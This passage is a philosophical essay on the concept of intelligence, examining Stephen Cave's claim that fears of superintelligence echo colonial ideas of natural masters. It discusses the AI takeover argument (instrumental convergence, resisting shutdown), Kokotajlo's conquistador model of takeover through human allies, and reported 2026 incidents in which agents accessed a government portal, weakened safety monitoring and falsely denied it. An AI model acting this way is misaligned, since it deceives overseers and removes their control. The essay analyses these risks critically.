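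In 2015 Hutter and Jan Leike proved that for any behaviour a computer could carry out, some choice of reference machine gives it nearly the highest possible intelligence score. An agent that presses the same button for ever, whatever happens, could score near the top. They also proved that an agent designed to get the highest possible score on one reference machine can get nearly the lowest possible score on another.

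With only two environments, an agent scoring 0.95 and 0.85 would beat both A and B however the environments were weighted. But Leike and Hutter proved that in the full set of environments, no agent beats another under every weighting. The set includes environments that reward only pressing the same button, and an agent that always presses that button does better there than agents that try anything else.

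Their reference machines are contrived, and a sensible one might give sensible rankings. The trouble is that nobody has a generally accepted way of saying which machines are sensible. (Nobody can calculate K exactly in general either, so any practical version of the test needs approximations.)

However, the choice of a reference machine is not obviously an ethical one. A mathematician who prefers one programming language to another is not taking a position on who deserves what. The example shows that the ranking depends on a choice, but a further argument is needed to show that the choice depends on ethical values. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li make that argument easier by counting any view about which actions or outcomes are more worth pursuing as an ethical value. They are almost certainly right about benchmarks under this broad definition, but "value-laden" then applies to the choice of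 nearly any research topic, which makes it a milder criticism than it sounds.

### Can a value-laden measure be accurate?

Risjord and colleagues argue that a term can describe and evaluate at once, using the example of segregation in American cities. In the late 1980s the sociologists Douglas Massey and Nancy Denton distinguished five patterns of segregation. One is unevenness, which they measured by the share of a minority group that would have to move for every neighbourhood to have the same mix as the whole city. They called a group "hypersegregated" if it scored at least 0.6 out of 1 on four of the five patterns.

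Hypersegregation is a thick concept. Massey and Denton counted living near the city centre as one of the patterns of segregation partly because the centre had the worst housing, and they set the threshold at four patterns because the harms add up. But Rima Wilkes and John Iceland needed only population counts and arithmetic to apply the concept to the 2000 census, so someone who thought segregation harmless would have got the same results. Wilkes and Iceland found that Black residents were hypersegregated in 29 metropolitan areas, Hispanic residents in two, and Asian and Native American residents in none.

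The same reasoning applies to much intelligence research. People's values explain why psychologists compare IQ scores with school results, but they don't affect how strong the correlation is. Someone who thinks schools teach the wrong things can calculate it too. Even Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li partly agree. They say that once researchers have settled the background questions, they should judge the results only by whether they are likely to be true.

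The comparison with segregation is weaker in one respect, because Massey and Denton could define unevenness before looking for ways to measure it, while intelligence researchers have often measured first and defined later. In 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring said that intelligence is what the tests test. Akbay, in *Psychometric Intelligence Research*, describes the defining, measuring and explaining of intelligence in the twentieth century as a closed circuit. This objection has much more force against the claim that a test measures intelligence than against the claim that its scores predict examination results, which anyone can check without settling what intelligence is.

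People can choose a task for a test without praising those who do it well. An optician who tests for colour blindness does not admire people who can tell red from green. A laboratory that tests whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon hopes for a low score. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li are right that a benchmark ranks systems as more or less successful, but a system can succeed at a task without that success being a merit.

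Description and praise are harder to separate in everyday use. In *Education without intelligence*, Gatley (2025) notes that British schools use tests of general ability to predict pupils' examination grades, and that teachers also call pupils intelligent to reward and encourage them. She argues that a concept can serve its purpose well and still harm the people it is applied to. A school could use the predictions to decide who needs extra help without telling any child that she is or isn't intelligent.

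### What "value-laden" establishes

If a measure of intelligence is value-laden, someone made a choice that the data did not settle, and it is fair to ask who made it and for what purpose. Different purposes can then justify different definitions. A government that wants safety rules to apply before a system becomes dangerous should prefer a definition of AGI that is easy to meet, because applying the rules too late would be much worse than applying them too early. The organizers of a prize for the first AGI would want a definition that is hard to meet.

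Some definitions of intelligence can still be better than others. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, borrows four tests from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who thought that definitions of this kind are more or less satisfactory, not right or wrong. A good one stays fairly close to ordinary usage, is exact, helps scientists discover general laws, and is simple. Defining intelligence as the time someone takes to run 100 metres would be exact and simple, but hardly anyone would recognize it as intelligence. None of these tests is moral, so people can criticize a definition without first agreeing about ethics.

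It also doesn't follow that a measure carries the particular associations that Cave's argument depends on. Anderson's argument would apply to intelligence even if Galton and Goddard had never lived, just as health is a thick concept regardless of what Victorian doctors thought of their patients, so it cannot show that anything has survived from their time. Lock-in is the only way Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li find values entering a test that connects the present with the past, and a historian would have to trace a particular choice to use it. The vocabulary questions in today's tests might be a place to start, since Binet and Terman used them too, but a question can survive for a century simply because it predicts well.

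## When the history of an idea counts against it

Even if Cave's history is correct in every detail, it doesn't show that people are wrong about AI, because an idea can start badly and still be true. Concluding that a belief is false because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy, a term Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel coined in 1934. Four years later, Hans Reichenbach warned against confusing how people discover a theory with how they justify it. Srinivasan (2019) explains in *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking* that Reichenbach was apparently answering the Nazis, who condemned theories of "Jewish origin", including his own. He had lost his post in Berlin in 1933 and wrote his 1938 book in exile in Istanbul.

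Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives the example of Karl Marx, who may have had a painful skin disease that is said to cause self-loathing. Somebody has suggested that this explains his views on alienation. Even if it does, anyone who wants to reject those views still has to find a flaw in Marx's reasons for them.

The objection can also take the form of a dilemma, as in Epstein's *History and the Critique of Social Concepts* (2010). If an idea with an oppressive past no longer oppresses anyone, its past is irrelevant. If it still does, a critic can find that out by studying the present, and the history is redundant. But the critic can still use history to decide where to look. Suppose politicians defend a voting district's boundaries by saying they help minority voters. If the critic learns that the people who drew the boundaries wanted to weaken those voters, that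 is a good reason to check what the boundaries do now.

### Debunking arguments

The origins of a belief matter more directly when they leave it with no support. Someone who chose a belief by tossing a coin has no reason to keep it once she remembers doing so. Kahane sets out the general form of this kind of argument, known as a debunking argument.

1. Some process explains why a person holds a belief.
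2. That process does not track the truth.
3. Therefore the person's belief is unjustified.

A process tracks the truth, roughly, if it would tend to produce a different belief if the facts were different. Kahane gives a doting mother's affection as an example of a process that doesn't, since she would admire her son's behaviour whether he did one thing or the opposite.

The first premise is hard to establish because every belief has some causes unrelated to its truth. Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, but that is no objection to relativity. The debunker has to show that the irrelevant cause kept anything that tracks the truth from influencing the belief. People also acquire beliefs for bad reasons and find good reasons later, so the debunker needs to know why people still hold the belief as well as how it began.

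Even a successful debunking argument doesn't show that the belief is false, since a belief chosen by coin toss can still be true. It also doesn't justify the opposite belief, which may have an equally poor origin.

Srinivasan doubts that such arguments achieve even this much. She imagines a critic telling her that she would not be a feminist if she had been to different schools. She would reply that her views rest on reflection about women's experiences, not simply on what her teachers believed. The critic can reject that description only if he already thinks this kind of reflection is unreliable, which is what he was supposed to prove. He may also refute himself, because his theory of knowledge has a history too. Srinivasan remarks that people are much more likely to accept one popular version of it if they have recently studied philosophy at Oxford.

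Her objections are strongest against attempts to debunk all of morality or religion at once. They do little to help the person with the coin, because everybody agrees that a coin toss is no guide to the truth. Cave's subject falls between the two. Nearly everyone today would agree that wanting an excuse for conquest is a poor guide to who is clever, but people dispute whether that motive has anything to do with what an AI researcher believes now.

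### Criticizing a concept whose claims are true

Debunking arguments are about beliefs, but Cave writes about a concept, and a concept by itself is neither true nor false. In *Debunking Concepts*, Queloz (2023) argues that people can have good reason to give up a concept without finding that anything they said with it was false. He describes a young woman who comes to suspect that the concept of chastity mainly serves men who want to restrain women's sexual behaviour. She can still agree with her neighbours about who is chaste, but she stops using the concept to guide how she lives.

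Epstein discusses a similar case from Sally Haslanger, a philosopher who studies ideology, the ideas that help keep an unjust arrangement going. A seventh-grade girl tells her mother that everyone knows crop tops are cute. Haslanger suggests that this is true by the standards of the girl's friends and false by her mother's, and that a social critic can defend the mother's standards as better. Epstein thinks it is a mistake to look for a falsehood here. The girl may be right about what is cute, and the problem may be the concept itself. Likewise, a physics professor who says that a student isn't brilliant enough could be right by his department's standards, and those standards could still be bad.

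Queloz adds that a concept's purpose may have changed since it originated. On one account, herders valued honour because no court or police force protected their cattle, and a reputation for avenging small thefts deterred thieves. People who can call the police have less need of honour. On this approach, whether the history of the concept of intelligence counts against it depends on who is using the concept and for what. Binet wanted to find children who needed special teaching, as schools still do, whereas Sepúlveda wanted to defend a conquest.

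### Four ways a past can matter

A concept's past could affect what people think today in at least four ways, and each would need its own kind of evidence.

| What the past left behind | Effect on judgment | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| The only support for a belief | People hold the belief with no good reason | A search for other arguments or evidence that finds none |
| Content in the definition | Using the word correctly commits people to an old assumption | Speakers who reject the assumption find that they can no longer apply the word |
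| Associations in people's minds | The word brings to mind things that are no part of its meaning | Experiments in which the word changes people's judgments |
| A direction for attention | People pursue some questions and neglect others | A comparison with people who use another concept, and a reason to think the neglected questions matter |

Statistics makes a good test case, because few people have strong feelings about it and its past is as bad as that of intelligence. Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", introduced regression and correlation in the 1880s while studying heredity. Karl Pearson, who gave correlation its standard formula in the 1890s, became the first Galton Professor of Eugenics at University College London. In 1925 he and Margaret Moul used statistics to argue against Jewish immigration to Britain.

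None of this is a reason to stop calculating correlations, because the methods have other support. Mathematicians can prove what the formulas do, and people who use them to make predictions can check the results. Researchers have also used the methods to get results that the inventors' theories did not lead them to expect. Wissler used correlation to discredit the kind of mental test that Galton favoured. Alice Lee, who worked with Pearson, undermined the idea that people with big skulls are cleverer. A reader who distrusts Pearson and Moul's conclusions about Jewish children can reject them and still use the formula.

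The definition of correlation contains nothing about eugenics or heredity. To find a correlation, a statistician expresses each measurement as a number of standard deviations (a measure of spread) above or below the average, multiplies the two numbers for each person, and averages the results. The word "regression" did once suggest something about heredity. Galton found that very tall parents had children who were tall but closer to the average. He called this "regression towards mediocrity" and explained it partly by what children inherit from more distant ancestors. But the same thing happens with any two measurements that correlate imperfectly. If marks in French and mathematics correlate at 0.5, pupils two standard deviations above average in French will typically be about one above average in mathematics, and the same holds in reverse. Very tall children also tend to have parents who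 are closer to average height.

A word can have bad content even when its definition looks harmless. In Epstein's example, "dork" may apply to anyone whose trousers are too short or too long, or who gets good grades. These criteria don't mention hierarchy, but a middle school's pecking order determined which ones were included. A critic of IQ tests might say the same about the tasks in them, but would then have to show that the testers' social preferences explain the choice of tasks better than the correlations between the tasks do. This kind of argument can also be taken too far. Epstein points out that the Nazis had the concept of a paperweight, and that fact shows nothing about paperweights.

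UCL took Galton's and Pearson's names off its buildings in 2020, so the names had come to have troubling associations for people. The word "correlation" is much less likely to make a student think of race. A psychologist could test this by giving two groups the same data, describing it to one group in terms of correlation and to the other in different words, and comparing their conclusions. As with intelligence, even a clear difference would not show that the history caused it.

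The history of statistics is most likely to matter today through what it leads people to study. Galton wanted to know who stood above whom and whether such differences ran in families, and correlation is well suited to that. But it can't detect a change that benefits everyone equally. If a better diet made every child in a town ten centimetres taller, the correlation between parents' and children's heights would stay the same. A researcher who looked only at correlations could report every number correctly and still miss the most important fact about those children. She could easily avoid this by also looking at the average height.

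A dispute that Srinivasan describes shows why arguments about attention are hard to settle. The historian Samuel Moyn argues that talk of human rights allowed inequality to grow by concentrating on whether people have enough. The philosopher John Tasioulas replies that one might as well complain that justice or mercy has not done enough to change the world. Srinivasan thinks Tasioulas misses the point, because Moyn is asking what the language of human rights helps powerful people to do. She is right about Moyn's question, but he still needs evidence that people would have done more about inequality if they had talked about something else.

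### Which of these Cave claims

Cave's 2020 paper is mostly about the influence of the concept's history. He writes that the history of intelligence "continues to inform beliefs", that the concept's link with the professional class "misdirects concerns", and that its link with dominance "fosters fears". His stated aim is to make the evaluative side of the concept explicit, which he calls "consciousness-raising", a term he borrows from the philosopher Simon Blackburn. In a talk reported by CSaP, a science policy centre at Cambridge, he said that doomsday views of AI stem only "in part" from how people have understood intelligence.

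When Cave calls the concept of intelligence thick, he is making a claim about its content, but that content does not include the right to rule. Jefferson could say, without misusing English, that Newton surpassed others in understanding but had no authority over them.

Cave relies on associations when he writes about who enters the technology industry. His points about climate change and professional jobs mostly concern attention.

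Cave comes closest to a debunking argument when he writes about superintelligence. He says the long association between intelligence and mastery makes the fear of clever machines "easier to understand". This is a fairly modest version of Kahane's first premise, because the history could explain part of the fear while there are also good reasons for it. To complete the argument, Cave would have to show that the case for AI risk has no other support, and he doesn't try to.

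In one place Cave does say that Hawking and his co-authors seem wrong to believe that intelligence produced everything civilization has to offer. He objects that people in the eighteenth century thought hard work and frugality mattered most, and that even Galton believed achievement took zeal and hard work as well as ability. These reasons for doubting the claim would be just as good if nobody had ever used the idea of intelligence to justify an empire.

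"Misdirects" is a stronger word than "informs" because it implies that people should be concerned about something else. For jobs, Cave supports this claim by citing research on who is most likely to suffer from AI. That is evidence about the present, as Epstein's dilemma would lead one to expect. The history offers a possible explanation for why commentators might have overlooked it. To show that this explanation is correct, a researcher would have to find people who did not grow up with the idea that the clever should rule and see whether they worry about different things.

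## Fear of superintelligence and the link between intelligence and domination

Cave thinks the fear of superintelligence is common in the West because people who grew up with the idea of natural masters will expect machines cleverer than themselves to enslave them. In his *Aeon* essay, he makes the same point about status. If people think the most intelligent should have the top places in society, they should expect more intelligent robots to push them to the bottom.

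His other explanation is that affluent White men have the most to lose. Cave says powerful AI would make them choose between handing over their position to the machines and giving up the idea that intelligence entitles anybody to such a position. He suggests that people outside this elite might worry less because they already live under others who claim to be superior.

The first explanation, Cave's, does not easily explain fear among people who sincerely believe that the cleverest should rule, since they have a reason to welcome a cleverer ruler. It works better for people who hold the belief because it justifies their own power. They have reason to fear a superintelligence because, by the same principle, it would have a stronger claim to rule than they do.

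### Wells and the Tasmanians

Cave's best literary evidence is H. G. Wells's novel *The War of the Worlds* (1898), in which Martians invade southern England. In the opening chapter, the narrator describes the Martians as "intellects vast and cool and unsympathetic" and supposes that humans seem as lowly to them as monkeys and lemurs seem to us. He warns readers not to judge the Martians too harshly, because European settlers had exterminated the Tasmanians within fifty years. He asks whether we are "such apostles of mercy" that we could complain of the same treatment.

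(Wells was wrong about the outcome. Fighting, disease and exile nearly destroyed the Aboriginal Tasmanians, but their descendants are still there.)

The passage shows that at least one influential writer had colonial conquest in mind when he imagined an invasion by superior minds. But Wells's Martians invade because their planet is cooling and drying out and they need a warmer one, and they don't claim a right to rule. They regard people as inferior animals, which makes them less reluctant to invade but isn't their motive. Despite their intellect, they die within weeks because they have no immunity to the Earth's bacteria.

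Cave's other examples fit his explanation less well. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, the robots are factory-made workers who rise up against their owners, which is closer to a slave revolt than to a takeover by natural masters. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the computer HAL kills most of the crew after it learns that the astronauts may disconnect it. In *Terminator 2*, the military system Skynet attacks after its operators try to shut it down. HAL and Skynet are protecting themselves from interference, which the philosophers who worry about AI explain without appealing to rank.

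### The argument in its authors' terms

In 1965 I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better machine, which could design an even better one. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

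Whether there would be an intelligence explosion depends on how quickly the work gets harder. Suppose researchers take 12 months to double a system's ability to do AI research, and the improved system then does the same work twice as fast. If every doubling takes the same amount of work, the next ones take 6 months, 3 months and so on, and the whole infinite series takes 24 months. If each doubling takes twice as much work as the last, each one takes 12 months. Progress would still be rapid, but people would have time to react.

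Good did not say what goals the machine would have. *AI vs IQ*, Cave's review of a book of essays on the subject, describes how the contributors disagree about this. A few follow Immanuel Kant in thinking that great intellect brings moral goodness. One of these, the cosmologist Frank Tipler, expects superintelligence to be inevitably good. Most follow David Hume, who held that reason by itself doesn't settle what anybody should want. Nick Bostrom's version of Hume's view is the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that nearly any level of intelligence could be combined with nearly any final goal. For example, a superb planner might aim to cure malaria or to make paperclips.

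Bostrom's other main claim, *instrumental convergence*, is that some intermediate aims are useful for almost any final goal. A system is usually more likely to achieve its goal if it stays in operation, keeps that goal, improves its abilities and acquires resources. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off, so it has a reason to prevent that, even if it has no survival instinct.

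Bostrom argues that a machine with the goal of making paperclips might gather resources and resist control to achieve it, even if it had no desire for domination. His argument is a reply to people who think that only a machine with human ambitions could be dangerous. *The Selfish Machine*, a paper on natural selection and AI, considers superior intelligences that do have "a human-like desire for domination".

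In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell compares people's position with that of gorillas. The ancestors of gorillas accidentally gave rise to the human line, and the gorillas' survival now depends on what people do. People can threaten that survival just by wanting the same land for something else, even if they don't hate gorillas or think themselves entitled to rule them.

### The same argument without "intelligence"

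Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, so the argument is fairly easy to state without the word.

1. Developers may build systems that are much better than people at achieving goals in a wide range of situations.
2. Being good at achieving goals does not ensure that a system's goals are ones people would approve of.
3. Nobody yet has a reliable way to give such a system goals that people would approve of, or to check that it has them.
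4. Whatever its goals, a system will usually do better at them if it keeps running, controls resources and avoids interference.
5. If its goals conflict with what people want, it will probably get its way.
6. There is therefore a serious risk that people will lose control.

None of these premises depends on a right to rule. Cave himself said on The Good Robot that Europeans treated their superior technology both as the means to conquer and as part of their right to conquer. The argument for AI risk concerns only the means, because an AI able to take control would be a reason to worry even if it had no right to rule.

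The old case for rule by the wise assumed that their superior reason would make their rule good for everyone else. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis denies that intelligence guarantees this. A reader strongly influenced by Aristotle should therefore find Tipler's optimism more natural than Bostrom's warnings.

But restating the argument does not fully answer Cave's worry. A system that is better than people at achieving goals of every kind, including goals that people oppose, will win a conflict with them almost by definition. The difficulty is now with the first premise, that a machine which reasons better will also be able to get more done in the world. The word "intelligence" makes this step easy to miss, and people who already think that intelligence produced everything good in civilization may take it without noticing.

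The New Atlantis' *AI Can't Beat Stupid* supports this objection with the example of Vladimir Putin. He needed other people to do what he wanted, and getting them to do it is not simple. Brilliant mathematicians seldom become dictators. The gorilla comparison has a similar weakness, because one person without tools is no match for a gorilla. People gained power over gorillas by cooperating and by inheriting tools and knowledge from earlier generations.

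Defenders of the argument can answer that machines might cooperate too. A company can run thousands of copies of one system, and the system doesn't have to persuade anybody to give it access to computers and bank accounts if customers already do. Whether machines could get this kind of cooperation and access seems to me the central question, and the answer depends on facts about machines and institutions.

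### Conquistadors as a model for takeover

Some people who worry about AI draw on colonial history themselves. In 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, published a blog post that used three conquests from the early sixteenth century to argue that a small force can take over a large region without overwhelming superiority.

| Conquest | European force | What else helped |
|---|---|---|
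| Hernán Cortés in Mexico, 1519–21 | About 500 men at the start, with 13 horses and a few cannons | Between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies in the final assault; smallpox |
| Francisco Pizarro in Peru, from 1532 | 168 soldiers | A civil war, an epidemic and alliances with Inca generals |
| Afonso de Albuquerque around the Indian Ocean, 1506–13 | Usually about 1,000 men | Better ships, local allies and more support from home |

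Kokotajlo credits the conquerors' success to technology and to "strategic and diplomatic cunning", which he attributes to experience. The Portuguese had spent a century seizing ports along the African coast, and Pizarro could copy Cortés. Kokotajlo rejects innate talent as the explanation, because too many exceptional commanders would have had to come from one small region at the same time. His account therefore differs from the old colonial story that Europeans won because they had better minds, though the two may sound alike.

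He brings up intelligence only when he turns to AI. No machine will have practised taking over the world, so he suggests that "perhaps an intelligence advantage would give it the same benefits" as experience. That may be true, but the conquests are not evidence for it, because by his own account they show what experience can do.

Readers of Kokotajlo's post objected that he had neglected disease. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires*, a textbook chapter, says that smallpox did as much to help Cortés take the Aztec capital as military resources and strategy did. In Peru, an epidemic had killed the emperor and helped start the civil war before Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo replied that smallpox struck Cortés's allies as well as his enemies, and that disease played no part in Afonso's victories. He is right about Afonso, but Afonso was seizing ports, which is much easier than conquering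 an empire. If disease was the main cause in the Americas, the lesson for AI is more about engineered pandemics than about cunning.

In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk from the same year, Kokotajlo described conquest as a diplomatic process in which the conqueror convinces people to obey. In the discussion afterwards, he estimated that 98% of Cortés's army was native. Another participant pointed out that the peoples of Mexico were often hostile to one another and looked for allies. The Tlaxcalans, who had long fought the Aztecs, had good reasons to use the Spaniards. The conquest was largely a war among Mexicans that left the Spaniards in power, though it can look like the work of a few hundred clever Europeans.

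This makes the conquests a poor model for a superior mind defeating everybody else, but it supports a different worry. Kokotajlo imagines a conflict between people with AI advisers and people without them, in which the advisers gradually become the real rulers of the winning side. To do this, the advisers would need willing human allies more than exceptional intelligence.

### Is too little intelligence the danger?

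In *Warning! Intelligence Not Included*, Hernández-Orallo (2017) argued that the danger is too little intelligence, or "infraintelligence", rather than superintelligence. A computer scientist who studies how to measure intelligence in people, animals and machines, he reviewed the usual worries about AI safety. These included a system that follows its instructions too literally, as when King Midas's wish turned his daughter to gold, and a household robot that cooks the family pet for dinner. He argued that a machine needs intelligence to avoid such mistakes, so people should ask whether to fear "supersilly robots".

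This is a good point about accidents, but it helps less with a system that understands what people want and does something else. A swindler usually understands his victims' wishes very well. If Hume and Bostrom are right, greater understanding will stop a machine from misreading people's wishes but won't make it act on them.

Hernández-Orallo grants that truly intelligent, autonomous systems would need watching, and cites Cave's history of intelligence and domination as a reason. He thinks the trouble comes more from the *variance* of intelligence, meaning how unequally it is distributed, than from the amount. His worry would apply to a government or company that had powerful AI when nobody else did, even if the AI obeyed every order. Of all the modern fears, this one is closest to Cave's history, because it concerns people using an advantage over other people.

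### Who is afraid

Cave supports his claim about affluent White men with a remark by Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI. In 2016 she wrote that such men were the loudest voices debating the dangers of superintelligence, and that for them the biggest threat was perhaps an artificially intelligent "apex predator". Cave quotes only the part about who is loudest. Boing Boing also quotes her next sentence: "But for those who already face marginalization or bias, the threats are here."

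Cave thinks these men fear superintelligence because they have the most to lose, whereas Crawford implies that they have few nearer dangers to worry about. Her New York Times article, *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, calls the warnings a distraction from the discrimination that existing systems cause.

She was also writing about who talks most, which is a poor guide to who is most afraid. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* observes that the loudest prophets of superintelligence are the people building it. The founders of AI companies are rich, mostly men, and sought after by journalists, so they would dominate the debate even if everyone were equally frightened.

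Polls are a better guide to what the wider public fears. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, reports a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll in which 38% of Americans said they were very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and another 35% said they were somewhat concerned.

Roser compares the political parties but not sexes or races, so the poll can't show whether White men worry more than others do. It does show that they aren't the only people who are worried. Non-Hispanic White men make up about 30% of American adults. Even if every one of them were among the 73% who are concerned, the other 43 percentage points would have to come from the remaining 70% of adults, so at least 61% of everybody else would be concerned too. The same calculation shows much less about strong fear. If every White man were *very* concerned, only 8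 points would be left, or about 11% of everybody else.

Other surveys, which ask about AI in general, give Cave's prediction little support, because the groups they find less positive about AI, young people and women, are not those with the most privilege to lose. Gallup (2026) found that Americans had become less positive about AI, especially young adults. According to Semafor, nearly half of those aged 18 to 29 think AI does more harm than good, compared with nearly four in ten of all adults. A Pew survey published in April 2025 found that men were more likely than women to expect AI to be good for the United States, both among the public and among AI experts.

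But people who dislike AI may be thinking about something other than superintelligence. In the survey Semafor describes, nearly eight in ten Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. Testing Cave's claim properly would require asking people about human survival or loss of control and comparing their answers by race, sex and income.

Comparisons between countries fit Cave's account better. Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, describes what Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West": wealthy countries with many daily users of AI tend to be more fearful about the future. Using AI does not seem to cause this fear, because Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) found that the most frequent users in the United States have highly positive opinions of it. Something else about these countries must explain the pattern, possibly the cultural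 inheritance that Cave describes.

Wealth, or a fear of losing well-paid work, could also explain the difference. Ipsos's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, which covered 32 countries, found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America more nervous. Latin America is hard to fit with Cave's explanation because Spain and Portugal took their ideas about natural masters there. He could reply that the descendants of conquered people learned a different lesson from those ideas. To decide between these explanations, researchers would need to compare countries that are equally rich and use AI equally often but have different intellectual traditions.

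### What AI agents did in 2026

Some of the evidence for AI risk does not depend on Aristotle's link between intelligence and domination. Fortune reported that by mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. In June, one of these agents broke into an Australian government portal that held Medicare data. OpenAI later described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of those agents then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI said the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence but admitted that it had no satisfying explanation.

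These incidents support the premise that developers cannot yet reliably control what their systems pursue. They are also consistent with the idea that a system may remove oversight because it gets in the way of a task, but they don't show that any machine wants to rule. Someone who had never come across the idea of natural masters could read the records and be just as worried.

Culture might also affect how the machines themselves behave. Language models learn from human writing, which contains many stories about machines that deceive people and rebel, and some researchers suspect that models pick up such behaviour from these stories. If they are right, the culture Cave describes is one cause of the danger, and that gives us little reason to fear it less.

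### Why people imagine slavery

Cave's history is more useful for explaining the form the fear takes. The argument for AI risk gives little reason to expect machines to *enslave* anyone, since a machine that does every job better than people has no use for slaves. Aristotle remarked that masters would not need slaves if looms could weave by themselves. People displaced by superior machines would be more like Russell's gorillas than like slaves. The history of who enslaved whom, and how they justified it, probably helps explain why so many stories and headlines are about slavery anyway.

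The history may also help explain why people so often picture the danger as a single mind far above their own. Wells compared people to monkeys, Chalmers compared them to mice, and Cave's review uses an earthworm. These comparisons all rank minds on a single scale, and anyone who thinks this way will look for danger at the top. They could easily overlook a dangerous system with narrow abilities, or a fairly ordinary one with powerful human allies.

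An audience that associates intelligence with authority may also pay more attention to a famous physicist's warning about AI than to a complaint from someone whom an algorithm has wrongly refused a loan. That could be unfair to the person refused the loan, but it would not show that the physicist is wrong. In *AI vs IQ*, Cave accepts that superintelligence may happen even if people project ancient fantasies onto it. He writes that he had once been a sceptic but was increasingly persuaded that there was good reason to take the idea seriously.

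## Hope in more intelligence, and the charge of eugenics

Many people who warn about superintelligence also expect wonderful things from it. Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark, Stuart Russell and Frank Wilczek wrote in 2014 that AI might be the last big event in human history. They also wrote that "everything that civilization has to offer is a product of human intelligence", and thought people might even end disease and poverty if AI magnified that intelligence. Some 8,000 people, Cave notes, signed a later open letter that repeated the claim about civilization. One of them was Demis Hassabis, a founder of the AI company DeepMind, who has said his goal is to "solve intelligence, and then use that to solve everything else", including climate change.

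The claim that civilization is a product of intelligence is plausible if "intelligence" means a capacity that a creature either has or lacks, since animals without it don't build hospitals. But the hope is about having *more* intelligence. Bread is a product of yeast, yet doubling the yeast makes bad bread. Similarly, it doesn't follow that twice as much intelligence would produce twice as much civilization.

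### What else progress needs

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei described what powerful AI could do if everything goes well. He imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works at least ten times as fast as a person. He then asked how much these geniuses could achieve, and listed five things that would limit them.

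- **The speed of the world.** Cells take time to grow, and a trial of a drug against brittle bones has to wait until some of the patients would have broken one.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists are already very clever, and what they lack is results from bigger accelerators.
- **Complexity.** Nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead, and extra intelligence helps only a little.
- **People.** Laws, habits and distrust slow down even inventions that work.
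- **Physics.** No amount of thought will get a signal to travel faster than light.

Amodei expects the geniuses to get round some of these limits eventually, for example by designing better experiments. He predicted that AI could produce 50 to 100 years' worth of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years, which is an enormous hope but still much less than solving everything else.

Most of the limits on Amodei's list don't apply to mathematics, because a mathematician needs no laboratory and nobody's permission. If more intelligence helps anywhere, it should help there, and in 2026 it did. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong in December, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results. Mathematicians had resolved fewer than that between 1992 and 2025.

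The economic evidence looks quite different. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had so far raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the stock market boom that came with it. These figures are a poor test of Hassabis's hope, since they mostly measure what companies spend on AI and how much richer shareholders feel. Productivity is more relevant, and Furman called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

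It is early to draw conclusions from this. American factories took about forty years to benefit much from electricity, because their owners had to redesign the buildings around it. But the contrast with mathematics is roughly what one would expect from Amodei's list, and it counts against the idea that solving intelligence would solve everything else. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, observes that world hunger doesn't persist simply because people lack intelligence. Farmers already grow enough food for everyone, and people go hungry because of poverty and war.

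### Other explanations of human success

Cave rejects the claim about civilization because people long valued other virtues as highly as intelligence, and because mental tests leave out a lot. He adds that the claim could be true if "intelligence" meant all human talents together. A defender might accept that wide meaning, but then a machine that proves theorems may have only a small part of what built civilization, and we should hope for less from it.

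The anthropologist Joseph Henrich offers a rival explanation in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). He thinks people did well mainly because they learn from one another, so that each generation inherits techniques no single person could have worked out. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills starved to death in the Australian interior, where the Yandruwandha people lived well. The explorers had been eating nardoo, a fern that destroys vitamin B1 unless prepared carefully. Nothing suggests that they were stupid, but they had learned only part of the method.

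A 2007 experiment by Esther Herrmann and her colleagues supports the same conclusion. They gave the same set of tasks to two-year-old children, chimpanzees and orangutans. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees at tasks involving space, quantities and causes, but were far better at learning a solution by watching someone else.

Henrich illustrates the point with two imaginary peoples, the Geniuses and the Butterflies. Each Genius has a 1 in 10 chance of making a certain invention in a lifetime, but has only one friend. Each Butterfly has a 1 in 1,000 chance and ten friends. Anyone with a friend who has the invention has a 1 in 2 chance of copying it from that friend. Let *p* be the share of people who have the invention once that share stops changing.

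1. A Genius goes without only by failing to invent it (a chance of 0.9) and failing to copy it from the one friend (a chance of 1 − *p*/2).
2. So *p* = 1 − 0.9 × (1 − *p*/2), which gives *p* = 0.1 ÷ 0.55, or about 18%.
3. A Butterfly has ten chances to copy, so *p* = 1 − 0.999 × (1 − *p*/2)¹⁰, which gives about 99.9%.

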